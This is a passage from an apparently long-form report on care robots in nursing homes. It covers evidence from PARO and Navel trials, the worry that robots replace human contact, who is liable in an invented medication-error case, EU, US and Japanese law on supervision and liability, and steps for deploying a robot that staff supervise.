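Staff then rated residents' symptoms and how burdensome they found them. The burden fell 3.3 points more on a 60-point scale in the homes with three sessions (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.3). Symptoms improved 2.0 points more on a 36-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant.

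These results are weaker than they look. The pandemic stopped the trial early, with 85 residents in the analysis instead of the planned 147. No group went without PARO, and staff in the once-a-week homes reported a much heavier burden from the start (9.5 points against 5.8). The staff who gave the ratings also knew how often residents used PARO. The scale measured how staff felt about residents' symptoms, so it doesn't show whether they had more time.

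Some evidence supports staff-led sessions. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology for people with dementia, describes PARO group sessions led by trained nurses. Residents with severe dementia had a stable quality of life and used less psychotropic medication. In an earlier Australian trial with fewer than 20 residents, those in supervised PARO groups enjoyed themselves more than those in a reading group. Both activities involved human attention, so attention alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

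Leading a session takes time, though. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, a review of robotic pets in care homes, includes a Spanish trial in which staff led PARO sessions of 30 to 40 minutes twice a week for 12 weeks, or 12 to 16 hours of a facilitator's time for each group.

None of these trials compared the same PARO sessions with and without a facilitator. The trials also differed in their residents and in the length and frequency of sessions, so we can't work out the facilitator's effect by comparing them. Inoue and colleagues say that earlier research repeatedly found caregivers' involvement to be important. A facilitator can at least notice when the seal isn't helping, which matters because very agitated people responded less well to PARO in the Australian research.

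For now, PARO seems worth using as an activity that staff plan and sometimes lead. A care home could also leave it with residents who enjoy it, but there is little basis for assuming that nobody needs to be around while they use it.

### Conversations led by a robot

Conversation is harder to hand over to a robot than the kind of company a stuffed seal provides. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), 35 people aged 70 or over talked to a small humanoid robot called Navel and to a person, in random order. Both the robot and the person asked questions, some of them personal. The researchers recorded participants' facial expressions and heart rates.

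Participants reacted similarly to the robot and the person. Fourteen smiled for more than half of the conversation with the robot, and 13 did with the person. Heart rates tended to be slightly lower with the robot, and the researchers suggest that participants were more relaxed with it. But the difference in heart rate was not statistically significant, and a study this small could easily miss a real difference in either direction.

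Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that social robots can relieve caregivers by carrying out structured tasks such as health surveys. But their experiment didn't save anyone's time, because an operator hidden in another room chose each of the robot's replies. The human partner was also a stranger. Edith might tell a stranger and a robot equally little about how she has been sleeping, but tell Maria much more.

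Almost all participants found the robot Navel friendly, but few wanted its attention, and some commented that it was no substitute for a human. None of the participants had dementia, and one session can't show whether a robot stays interesting. A robot could reasonably ask Edith the same ten health questions every week, as long as she still has someone to talk to about the answers.

### The substitution objection

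The philosophers Sparrow and Sparrow doubt that she would. They argue that pressure to save money will turn robots meant to assist caregivers into replacements for them. They worry even about cleaning robots, since a cleaner may be one of the few people an older person talks to all day. This challenges the assumption in the table's laundry column that no contact is lost. If the care worker who brings back Edith's clothes usually stays to chat, the laundry robot reduces contact too.

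Amanda and Noel Sharkey raise a similar concern about reduced human contact. They add that people may feel like objects if machines lift or move them without regard for their wishes. The care worker who compared Hug's passengers to luggage had much the same worry.

The evidence only partly supports these fears. Japanese homes with robots did not employ fewer people, which counts against the simplest objection, that robots replace caregivers. But residents can lose human contact even when no jobs are cut. This happened at Sakura, where staff spent time on robots that they would otherwise have spent with residents.

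One reply to the objection is that some people would rather have a machine help them with intimate tasks. Emmer De Albuquerque Green, in *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?*, says that some may like the idea of a robot helping them wash and dress. The best evidence is the Hong Kong survey, which asked about a hypothetical robot. People who depended on others for care leaned towards the robot for bathing.

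Caregivers are more doubtful. Nursing staff generally prefer to use robots for heavy or indirect work, and Eggleston and colleagues cite a survey in Hungary in which family caregivers were also hesitant about robots for feeding and personal care. Their concerns deserve attention because they know how these tasks can go wrong. But residents are the ones who have to undress, so a home should not let caregivers' preferences overrule a resident who wants the robot.

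Still, someone who chooses a robot for her bath because she wants privacy has not asked for less company. If bathing gave her half an hour a day with a care worker, the home should offer her that time in some other form so that her choice doesn't leave her lonely.

Another reply is that human contact isn't always welcome. Ito, a resident with dementia at Sakura, became very attached to PARO. She wanted to eat with it, took it to her room and spoke to people less often. Some staff thought it was good for her, and others feared she was withdrawing into her own world. Hundt argues that PARO may have given her relief from noise and social demands. Taking it away to make her socialise, he argues, could deny her a choice she was entitled to make.

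This is a useful correction, since staff can easily assume that more company is always better. But it is only a possible explanation, and the book includes little about how Ito herself saw it. Staff could have learned more by offering her a quiet visit from someone she liked. If she regularly declined and seemed content, leaving her with the seal would be reasonable. If she put the seal down to talk, she may have been using it because the common room was too loud or nobody else was available.

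### When the employer cuts staff

No study of the Japanese homes followed an employer that bought robots and then cut staff, so we have to work out the likely effects. In a home with 60 residents, the hypothetical robot described earlier would do 30 hours of staff's work a day but need ten hours of staff time, for a net saving of 20 hours. If the manager relied on a brochure that mentioned only the 30 hours and cut shifts by that amount, the remaining staff would be ten hours short every day.

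Caregivers will probably make up those hours by spending less time on complementary care, such as conversation, because it can be postponed. Residents still need medication and help with the toilet, and the robot stops working if nobody charges it. The robot's log will list the tasks it finished, but there will be no record that a caregiver used to stay with a resident for ten minutes after breakfast.

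This loss can affect residents' health as well as their mood. Hundt notes that care workers often sense small changes in a resident's behavior before a health crisis. A worker who sees Edith only when the robot needs help is less likely to notice that she has stopped finishing her sentences.

Even if the manager has the right figures and cuts only 20 hours, residents are no better off. They have as much contact as before with the laundry robot, but each loses half an hour of it a day with the washing robot. The home could defend the cut if it would otherwise have to close for lack of staff, but it could not claim that the robot had freed staff to spend more time with residents.

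Japanese homes may have had unusually little reason to make such staffing cuts. The homes in the 2017 study were all non-profit, the government fixed their prices, and care workers were hard to find. The law left room for cuts, since it requires only one care worker or nurse for every three residents and long-stay homes averaged one for every 1.2. At that average, a home with 60 residents would have 50 such staff and legally need 20, though the real margin is smaller because many of the 50 work part-time. A for-profit chain with plenty of applicants might choose differently.

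Employers can also make jobs worse without cutting them. An earlier version of the 2017 study, by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, found that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses. The researchers saw this as consistent with a lighter burden of care, but a nurse who relied on overtime pay might not welcome it. Care workers in an Oxford project told Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues that they feared lower pay, heavier workloads and unpaid hours learning new technology. If these fears come true, experienced staff may leave, and residents would lose the people who know them best.

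The Gulf Today opinion article *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) warns that governments and companies may use robots to avoid harder reforms such as higher wages. Wright's research gives this some support. According to Marshall, low pay seemed to be a bigger barrier to finding staff at Sakura than the difficulty of the work, and a lifting robot does not raise pay.

Some homes want robots for the opposite reason. The Los Angeles Times' *Desperate for workers, aging Japan turns to robots for healthcare* (2019) describes Minami Tsukuba, a Japanese home that hoped to improve care by reducing the number of residents per caregiver from three to 2.5. For 60 residents, that would mean 24 caregivers instead of 20, and the home would still have to find and pay the four extra caregivers.

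## Who answers when a supervised robot does harm

A care home that cuts staff after buying a robot can still list a nurse on the rota as the robot's supervisor. If the robot then harms a resident, people are likely to blame that nurse first.

An invented case, extending the example of Edith's wrong tablet, shows who else might have to answer. As before, the pharmacist made no mistake, but an update has changed how the robot reads labels. The maker told the home only that the update contained "improvements". A shift has also been cut, so Ruth, the supervising nurse, is covering another floor. The robot hands out 60 cups of tablets between eight and nine each morning. One morning it can't read from the label whether a cup is for Edith or for the man next door, so it sends a picture of the label to a remote operator who works for the maker. The operator can't see Edith's prescriptions, has 20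 seconds to choose, and chooses wrongly. Edith swallows her neighbour's blood-pressure tablets, faints and breaks her hip.

Ruth had 15 minutes for the robot that morning, and she needs about a minute to check a cup against a prescription. Even if she had spent all 15 minutes checking cups at random, she would have had only a one-in-four chance of checking Edith's.

| Who | What they controlled | What they owed Edith |
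|---|---|---|
| Maker | The software, the update and what the operator could see | To test the update, describe it honestly and make the robot withhold any cup it could not identify |
| Care home | Staffing, and whether the robot ran that morning | To give the supervisor enough time, or stop the robot |
| Remote operator | The choice between two cups | To refuse to choose without enough information |
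| Ruth | 15 minutes of checking | To use them well, and to warn the manager that she could not supervise from another floor |

The operator and Ruth can meet these duties only if their employers let them. An operator whose pay depends on how many requests he clears loses money when he refuses one. Ruth may have warned the manager last month and seen nothing change.

### Is anyone responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. We usually hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. But neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict everything it will do. If the robot misreads a label in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, it may seem that nobody is responsible for Edith's broken hip.

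The gap in responsibility is narrower than it seems, because the maker could foresee that the robot would misread some labels, even though it couldn't foresee this particular misreading. If tests showed one error in 5,000 cups, a home that hands out 60 cups a day should expect about one error every 83 days. A company that sells the robot knowing this is responsible for the harm those errors cause, even if it can't predict which cups will be wrong.

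There may still be nobody to blame, since accidents can happen even when both the maker and the care home are careful. But even then, Edith can be owed compensation and an explanation.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses high-profile accidents to describe how blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even though the operator had little control over the machine. The operator protects the machine's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, which reproduces a newspaper column on the idea, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France jet and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

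At Three Mile Island in 1979, a light on the control panel went out when the system sent a command to close a valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. A care robot's log can mislead a nurse in the same way. From the entry "Edith, 8:04, delivered", the nurse can tell that the robot released a cup at 8:04, but not whose tablets were in it.

The Uber case is less clear-cut because the safety driver was in a moral crumple zone but had also done something wrong. The car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, but prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

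One way to judge Ruth is to ask whether another competent nurse, with the same 15 minutes and the same information, would have caught the error. Another nurse probably wouldn't have, so punishing Ruth would do little to protect the next resident. If Ruth had spent the 15 minutes on her phone, she would deserve some blame, but the maker and the manager would be just as responsible as before.

### Does shared accountability close the gap?

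A common reply to the responsibility gap is that institutions can share accountability if they settle their duties beforehand. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) takes this approach, dividing responsibility among three levels: the caregiver and care recipient, who should decide together whether to use a robot; care homes and robot makers; and politicians and the bodies that run the health system. The council wanted this division to be transparent so that responsibility would not erode, and thought it should always be clear who is responsible for a robot's proper use.

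Some of the council's recommendations would have helped Edith directly. The council recommended requiring care homes to maintain, check and update their robots and to keep confirming that each resident still needs them. It said managers should pay attention to nurses' practical experience when deciding how to use a robot, which might have made Ruth's warning harder to ignore. It also wanted good evidence that a robot improves care before its use becomes standard, and opposed paying for robots by cutting necessary funds elsewhere in care.

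Clear duties close much of the responsibility gap for the maker and the manager. The remote operator is harder to hold responsible, because the care home may not know there is one. An operator who works for a subcontractor in another country will probably not be on the list of responsible people kept at the nurses' station.

Shared accountability also depends on records. Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, leaving the driver with no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that accountability must rest with those who design, make and deploy such systems, not with workers. To defend herself, Ruth would need the picture of the label, the software version and the operator's choice, all of which the maker holds.

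Even with good records, a resident with a broken hip, like Edith, shouldn't have to work out which of four parties failed her. It would be better if the home were liable to her for the whole mistake and then recovered money from the maker. The home chose the robot and can buy insurance, whereas Edith had no say in the contract. This may still seem unfair to a home that can't inspect the software, and a small home might struggle to get its money back from a large manufacturer.

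### What European law requires of supervision

The European Union's AI Act has separate supervision rules for makers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. A safe stop matters for a lifting robot, but it doesn't help a patient who has already swallowed a tablet they shouldn't have taken.

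The maker must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, although a warning alone may do little to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe the Act's division of responsibility for this bias between makers and deployers as asymmetric.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A care home would have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It would have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents immediately. It would have to stop using the system if it had reason to think the system was dangerous. It would also have to tell staff before introducing the system.

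These rules are clearly better than just naming a supervisor on a rota. If Ruth had no power to stop the robot, the home would be in breach. But the article does not mention time or staffing levels, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time to check the cups. The home could argue that Ruth was trained, had the authority to stop the robot and could have phoned for help.

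Neither article was yet in force for care robots in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The rules were postponed partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards had come out by then.

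### Which care robots do the rules cover?

AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or a regulated product in itself, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that makes a gas appliance more efficient, which counts as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, a label reader should count as a safety component if a misreading could poison someone, even if the maker advertises it for another purpose. But the tablet robot may not need an outside assessment, in which case its AI would not meet the conditions for high-risk.

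The Omnibus made a more fundamental change for robots that count as machinery by taking them out of the part of the AI Act where Articles 14 and 26 apply directly. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must include the human oversight requirements of Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. European machinery law will therefore require makers to build robots that a nurse can supervise, without requiring care homes to provide a nurse who is able to supervise them.

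The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, a date IBF Solutions lists among the corrections to the original text. An older directive applies until then. The new regulation requires that the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine be able to follow it remotely and stop it. This rule is mainly about movement, so Ruth might see on a screen that the robot had reached the right bed, but not that it was carrying the wrong cup.

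How medical device law treats a robot depends on the purpose its maker gives it. A robot that measures vital signs for clinicians would probably be a medical device that needs outside assessment. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, lists AI safety components in medical devices under the August 2028 date. Both articles would then apply directly. Ordinary patient hoists are in the lowest-risk class of medical devices, and their makers generally assess them without an outside body. If a lifting robot stayed in that class, its AI would not be high-risk by this route.

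| Care robot | Main safety law | Human oversight rules for makers | Supervision duties for care homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries supplies | Machinery | Through machinery law by August 2028, if the AI is high-risk | Not under Article 26 |
| Measures vital signs for clinicians | Medical devices | Probably from August 2028 | Probably from August 2028 |
| Keeps people company and reads their emotions | General product safety | Probably from December 2027 | Probably from December 2027 |
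| Keeps people company without reading emotions or making medical claims | General product safety | None under Article 14 | None under Article 26 |

The tablet robot could be in the first row or the second, depending on whether it counts as a medical device. It probably does if it selects doses from patients' data, but is unlikely to if it only carries cups. Oddly, a home could have stricter supervision duties for a talking robot that estimates whether Edith is sad than for one that brings her tablets.

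Older models may escape the high-risk rules for longer. If a maker has put at least one unit of a model on the market before the rules take effect, it can keep selling that model without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Makers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private home could therefore buy a new robot in 2029 that is exempt from rules that took effect in 2028. Makers could face large costs depending on whether an update to the label reader counts as a significant change.

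Care homes that use AI must already take steps to help their staff understand it, but since July 2026 the law has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Since August 2026, makers of new talking robots have generally had to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI. Neither duty would have given Ruth more time to check the tablets.

### Who pays for Edith's hip?

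The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, helps Edith more than the rules on supervision do. It applies to products that makers put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Edith would have to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone at the company was careless.

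Software counts as a product under the directive, and a maker is responsible for defects in updates it controls. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the case is still too technical for Edith to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided she shows that this is likely. The maker could try to rebut that presumption.

Ruth's failure to check the cup would not reduce what the maker owes Edith, because the directive does not let a company pay an injured person less when somebody else also contributed to the harm. This works against the moral crumple zone, at least where money is concerned. The company could still try to recover part of the cost from the home, and it could blame Ruth in the newspapers.

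The directive does not cover the missing shift. To claim against the home, Edith would normally have to rely on national negligence law and prove that understaffing contributed to her injury. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made some such claims easier to prove. A robot sold before the December deadline generally remains under the 1985 directive, which lets a maker argue that the defect probably did not exist when the product was first supplied. That defence could greatly help a company whose update caused the error.

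The German Ethics Council had suggested strict liability that makers could not disclaim, rules on the burden of proof, and insurance. The new directive largely provides the first two but does not require makers to carry insurance. If the robot came from a start-up that has since gone bankrupt, Edith could have a good claim and still receive nothing.

### The United States and Japan

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, and product liability is mostly state law. Many states follow the "learned intermediary" rule, under which the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their clinician. If a court extended this rule to the tablet robot, a technical notice about label errors could protect the maker even if Edith never heard of it. The rule would shift responsibility towards the professional, as in a moral crumple zone.

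American federal rules demand more of the home. They require most nursing homes to keep medication error rates below 5% and residents free of any significant medication error. The rules cover what residents receive, so they apply whether a nurse or a robot hands it out. The 5% limit alone would be weak protection, because if each of the 60 cups counted as one dose, two wrong cups a day would be within it. But the error that led to Edith's fall would breach the second requirement, and the home could not defend itself by pointing to Ruth's name on the rota.

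Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 covers manufactured goods, so faulty software inside a robot can make the robot defective. But the maker is liable for defects in the product as delivered, which makes the Act a poor fit for faults introduced by a later update. For a fault of that kind, Edith might do better to sue for negligence.

### What her profession expects of Ruth

Codes for nurses mostly assume that a nurse delegates to another person. Under the British Nursing and Midwifery Council's *The Code*, nurses must delegate only tasks the other person is competent to do. They must also make sure the person has adequate supervision and confirm that the result meets the required standard. If we apply these rules to the robot, Ruth should have known how often it misreads labels and confirmed that the right tablets reached Edith. But it was the manager who chose to delegate the tablets to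 the robot and then made Ruth its supervisor.

The American Nurses Association's 2015 *Code of Ethics for Nurses* went further, holding nurses accountable for their practice even when a system or technology fails. On a fair reading, Ruth answers for her own practice, including how she used her 15 minutes and whether she trusted a log she had reason to doubt. She does not answer for an update that nobody told her about. A hospital could, less fairly, use the code to blame her for everything the robot does.

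The International Council of Nurses' *Code of Ethics for Nurses* (2021) mentions care robots by name. It tells nurses to ensure that care remains centred on the person and that such devices support human relationships without replacing them. This is a good aim, but a nurse can't ensure it if the manager decides how many people work on each floor.

The most useful professional duty in this case may be to raise safety concerns, which the British code also requires. A nurse's written warning that she can't supervise the robot from another floor might persuade the manager to stop it. If it doesn't, the warning would show that the home knew about the danger. The German Ethics Council also wanted nursing courses to cover new technologies and their ethics. Such courses could teach nurses when to refuse a supervising role.

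### Supervision or a supervisor's name?

As written, the AI Act requires more than naming a supervisor. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and Article 26 requires that the people assigned to do so have competence and authority. Both requirements would be pointless if any nurse on the rota could fill the role. A care home that assigned supervision to someone who could not stop the robot would break the law once the rules applied to the home.

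The law does not require a care home to show that its supervisor catches errors. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert, Walter, who warns that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". The Act partly encourages this view, because a home can document a nurse's training and authority much more easily than how many of the robot's errors she would catch. A home could measure this by planting errors, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires it to.

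Article 26 will not even require a competent supervisor for robots that count as machinery. National care law and the ordinary duty of care may fill some of that gap, but they vary by country, and courts often apply them only after someone has been hurt. The liability rules may do more to make manufacturers support supervision, since a company that has to pay even when Ruth misses an error has a good reason to make errors easier to catch. The home has less reason to restore the missing shift if Edith's lawyers pursue only the manufacturer.

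The law would come closer to requiring workable supervision if it also made deployers record how much time supervisors have and what they check. With those records, an inspector could see that Ruth, who was supervising the robot, could have checked only 15 of the 60 cups.

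## Putting a supervised robot into service

Ruth's manager could have found the problem with the 60 cups before the robot arrived by working out how long it takes to check them and who would be working on the floor at eight o'clock. Many care workers who have never used a robot already ask for this kind of planning.

### What nursing assistants in Chengdu asked for

*Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 31 nursing assistants at five care homes in Chengdu, in south-western China. The homes had between 65 and 720 beds. Fifteen of the assistants worked at least 12 hours a day, and most had four days off a month.

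Only four of the 31 interviewees had used a robot. Another 12 had seen one working, and the other 15 knew about robots from the news or social media. One had watched an online video of a robot hitting an older person and did not know whether it was real. The interviews therefore show what people who know care work expect from robots, which may differ from what happens once robots are in use.

The table shows how many assistants raised each point. An and colleagues warn against using these counts to measure how common or important a view is.

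| What they wanted from robots | What they thought would get in the way | What they wanted first |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive physical work (12) | Weak outside support (14) | Robots better suited to real care (11) |
| Safety monitoring and warnings (11) | New risks to residents (12) | Trials in real care (10) |
| Simple conversation and emotional support (9) | Unclear division of work (9) | Training (9) |
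| Routine checks, such as sorting medication (8) | Too little time and organisational support (7) | Assessment and clear rules (8) |

Some of the wishes were about residents' freedom as well as the strain on assistants' backs. One assistant felt bad about restraining people who kept trying to stand up, and hoped a robot could follow them around instead. Another had to check rooms every two hours at night, which woke residents who then couldn't get back to sleep. A third admitted getting irritated when a resident kept asking the same questions, and thought a robot could keep answering them. That could leave the assistant with more patience for other conversations, although someone should still find out whether the resident keeps asking because he is anxious.

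The assistants were unsure what would be left for them to do. If the robot does the task, one asked, "then what would I be doing?" She also wondered whether she would have to watch for malfunctions while caring for residents. Another, who looked after seven or eight people, expected to be assigned more once robots arrived and wanted to know how the pay would change.

The assistants also foresaw accidents that a robot could cause by doing what it was told. One resident, for example, says "sit down" when he wants to stand up. A robot helping someone into trousers might not notice that the person's leg doesn't bend, and break it. The assistants knew of no quality standards for such robots, and one asked who would be at fault if a robot detected danger but raised no alarm.

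Several participants wanted to begin with tasks that involve no contact with residents. One participant would judge a robot by watching it help turn someone in bed. Others asked for hands-on training in their own care home and for buttons with Chinese labels.

Managers helped choose the interviewees, and only five of the 18 invited homes took part, so the assistants may work for better employers than most. Twelve assistants described supportive workplaces. One said that managers responded to mistakes with training, but another remembered being fined for breaking a rule that nobody had explained to her.

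### A sequence for a care home

These requests fit into a longer sequence of steps, some with much better evidence than others.

| Step | What the care home does | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess need and staffing | Defines the problem and counts staff hours with and without the robot | Studies of staff time, such as Wright's fieldwork at Sakura |
| 2. Set task limits | Lists what the robot may do, and with which residents | Expert judgement and interviews with care workers |
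| 3. Obtain consent | Asks each resident, and keeps asking | Law, ethics and some research on what older people want to control |
| 4. Pilot | Tries a few tasks with a few residents | Field studies that found problems earlier tests had missed |
| 5. Train | Lets staff practise on site, including stopping the robot | Interviews with care workers |
| 6. Name a supervisor for each shift | Gives that person time and authority | Expert judgement, supported by experiments on missed errors |
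| 7. Plan for breakdowns | Decides who takes over the robot's work | Experience from long-running deployments |
| 8. Report incidents | Records harm and near misses, then acts on them | Expert judgement, partly borrowed from industrial robotics |
| 9. Review or withdraw | Compares the results with limits it set beforehand | Evidence that use often declines, and judgement about when to stop |

No known study has compared care homes that follow such a sequence with homes that don't. The order is flexible. For example, staff who take part in the pilot need training and a breakdown plan before it starts, and the rest can learn from them later.

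A home should ask residents and staff separately what they need, because they may want different robots. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports two South Korean surveys, one of 104 people over 65 living in the community and one of 115 nursing-home workers. The older people most often wanted safety checks while they used the bathroom (32.7%), and almost 30% worried that fewer people would come to see them. The workers found moving people the most burdensome part of their job, and most often wanted a robot that walks with residents to prevent falls (39.1%).

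The home should also ask whether it needs a robot. A bed sensor might do the night checks that the Chengdu assistant wanted, without a robot entering the room. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues consider it an open question when a robot adds value beyond fixed sensors.

A pilot should include nights and weekends, because a robot that works well on a Tuesday morning may fail when two people are covering the whole building. Care workers can also help design the pilot. According to idw, a German science news service, Kiel University of Applied Sciences worked with care staff on ways to use humanoid robots in daily activities, such as dancing and quizzes, and produced a guide for other homes.

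One named contact cannot supervise a robot on every shift. Someone who works 40 hours a week is present for 24% of the week's 168 hours. That is enough for a robot that staff switch on for an afternoon activity, but a monitor that runs day and night needs at least five people to take turns supervising it, allowing for holidays.

The Chengdu homes would face a further difficulty, because each assistant there looks after particular residents until they die, and colleagues know those residents less well. A robot's supervisor might therefore be responsible for its work with people she hardly knows. She would need brief notes on each of them, noting, for example, that one man says "sit down" when he means the opposite.

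Plans for a breakdown have to cover how care will continue as well as how to deal with the robot. If a robot that delivers tablets stops working, someone needs an up-to-date list of who takes what and enough time to hand out the tablets. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues cite STRANDS, a long-running project on autonomous robots, as evidence that simple robots with reliable charging stay in use longer than robots that have more features but keep needing help.

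An incident report should record what happened, who was supervising, how many other duties that person had and which software version the robot was running. Staff should also report near misses, such as a wrong cup that a resident noticed in time. The assistant who was fined in her first weeks would have had good reason to keep quiet about a near miss. A home that wants honest reports needs to tell staff in advance that it will not punish them for reporting an ordinary mistake.

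As with the pass marks for testing, the home should decide before the pilot which results would make it withdraw the robot.

### Consent for residents with dementia

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that consent in care is rarely a single event, because residents' cognition changes, staff rotate and relatives visit. A signature on the day someone moves in is therefore not enough. They treat the right to refuse, pause or mute a device as part of privacy. Their view is expert judgement, informed by research in which older people valued safety features but resisted constant recording.

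A person with dementia may still be able to consent. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, capacity means the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Someone who can remember the relevant information only briefly may still be able to decide. If Edith developed dementia, she might be able to decide whether she wanted the robot to visit her now, but not whether the maker could store her conversations for six months.

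The home can therefore ask Edith about each visit, in a short sentence and with the robot in view. Whoever has legal authority to act for her may need to decide about storing and sharing data. That person should consider what Edith wanted when she could still explain it, as well as how she reacts to the robot today.

The longer-term agreement needs renewal too. A reasonable rule is to review it every three months, and sooner if the robot gets a new function, records something new or starts to upset her. The three-month interval is a matter of judgement, but the earlier reviews matter because these events change what she originally agreed to.

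Edith might refuse without saying no, for example by turning away, pushing the robot's arm or going quiet. Someone who knows her is more likely to understand what she means. When she refuses, staff should stop the session, write down what happened and offer another session on a different day. If she refuses most times, they should stop offering.

Residents have a real choice to refuse a robot only if someone can provide the care instead. Suppose a robot helps 60 residents wash and ten refuse it one morning. If each needs 30 minutes with a care worker, the home must find five hours of staff time. A home that has already cut those hours will be tempted to persuade residents who refuse the robot to accept it.

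Relatives can add to the pressure, since they sometimes want more monitoring than the resident does. A daughter's signature should not override her mother's refusal of a conversational robot, because going without it does little harm. The decision is harder with a fall monitor. If a resident who cannot weigh the danger refuses one, the home may have legal grounds to use it anyway, depending on the country. The home should first try something she might mind less, such as a pressure mat beside the bed or an extra round by the night staff.

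A resident may forget that a silent monitor is there, and then she cannot refuse it. A light that shows when it is recording helps, and so does an off switch she can reach. The home also has to get consent from anyone who shares her room and tell visitors about the monitor.

### What to measure

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend using the same few measures from the first tests through to long-term use. No one has tested these measures as a set, but each can reveal a problem that the robot's accuracy figure would not show.

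The home can measure how much unnecessary work the robot creates by counting false alarms per resident per day. In a home with 60 residents, even one false alarm per resident every two days would add up to 30 a day, or two hours of staff time at four minutes each. The home should also count missed emergencies, because a less sensitive monitor gives fewer false alarms but may miss more emergencies.

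Time to recover from faults matters because residents still need the help the robot was giving. If a robot runs for 100 hours between faults and staff can fix it in two, it is available about 98% of the time. If each fault instead takes away 25 working hours while the home waits for a technician, availability falls to 80%. Recovery time should be counted from when the robot fails, not from when somebody notices. Otherwise, a reminder robot that stopped on Friday evening may appear to have recovered within ten minutes because staff fixed it that quickly once they noticed on Monday.

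The home needs to measure staff workload before the robot arrives, and then include the time staff spend charging, cleaning, fetching and supervising it. Without that baseline, a manager can easily credit the robot with time that staff saved for some other reason. The home could also use the figures to answer the Chengdu assistant who wondered whether more residents would mean more work.

Use after the novelty fades shows whether residents want the robot or were only curious about it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that interest often declines after the first weeks, and suggest tracking both minutes of use and the share of residents who take part. Total minutes could stay high even if only a couple of residents still use the robot.

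It also helps to record how often staff offer the robot. If residents turned down eight of ten offers, they are probably tired of it. If staff offered it only twice that month, residents may still like it, and the home should find out why staff aren't offering it more often.

The researchers also suggest counting how often people pause the robot, mute it or opt out. Frequent pauses could mean that the robot is intrusive. If nobody pauses it, residents may either be happy with it or not know where the button is.

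Staff should see these figures and discuss them every few weeks. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also recommend a short risk register that names someone responsible for each known problem.

### Emma, Oskar and other robots in German care homes

Emma and Oskar are two Navel robots, the same small humanoid model that talked with older people in the experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues. The Evangelische Heimstiftung, a large non-profit care provider, has used them in care homes in Albershausen and Mannheim since late 2023. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, published an account of the provider's experience in *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (2026).

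The provider followed several of the steps above. It held meetings for staff and relatives, carried out a data protection assessment and trained staff for two days. Taking part was voluntary, and residents could withdraw at any time. According to the Evangelische Heimstiftung, each home also has a contact person for questions about the robot.

Members of the activity staff supervise Emma and Oskar as "Navel companions". A companion starts each session and stays with the robot while it talks to one resident or a group of up to five, usually for 10 to 30 minutes. The companion can repeat a question that a resident didn't hear, or end a conversation that upsets a resident.

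Many residents enjoyed the robots, and one said, "I have grown attached to him." But Evangelische Heimstiftung's *Viel Freude bei Bewohnern, hohe Erwartungen bei Mitarbeitenden* (2025) reports that Navel can't move around on its own and that staff often spent more time on activities than before. The provider still ordered two more robots and kept the robots Emma and Oskar to study what happens after the novelty fades.

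Putting a supervised robot into service can be sensible if the aim is to make residents' days more enjoyable and the home can spare the hours. However, the provider's own institute ran the study, using observations, video recordings, interviews and questionnaires. These methods can't show how much residents would have enjoyed the same half hour with the companion but without the robot.

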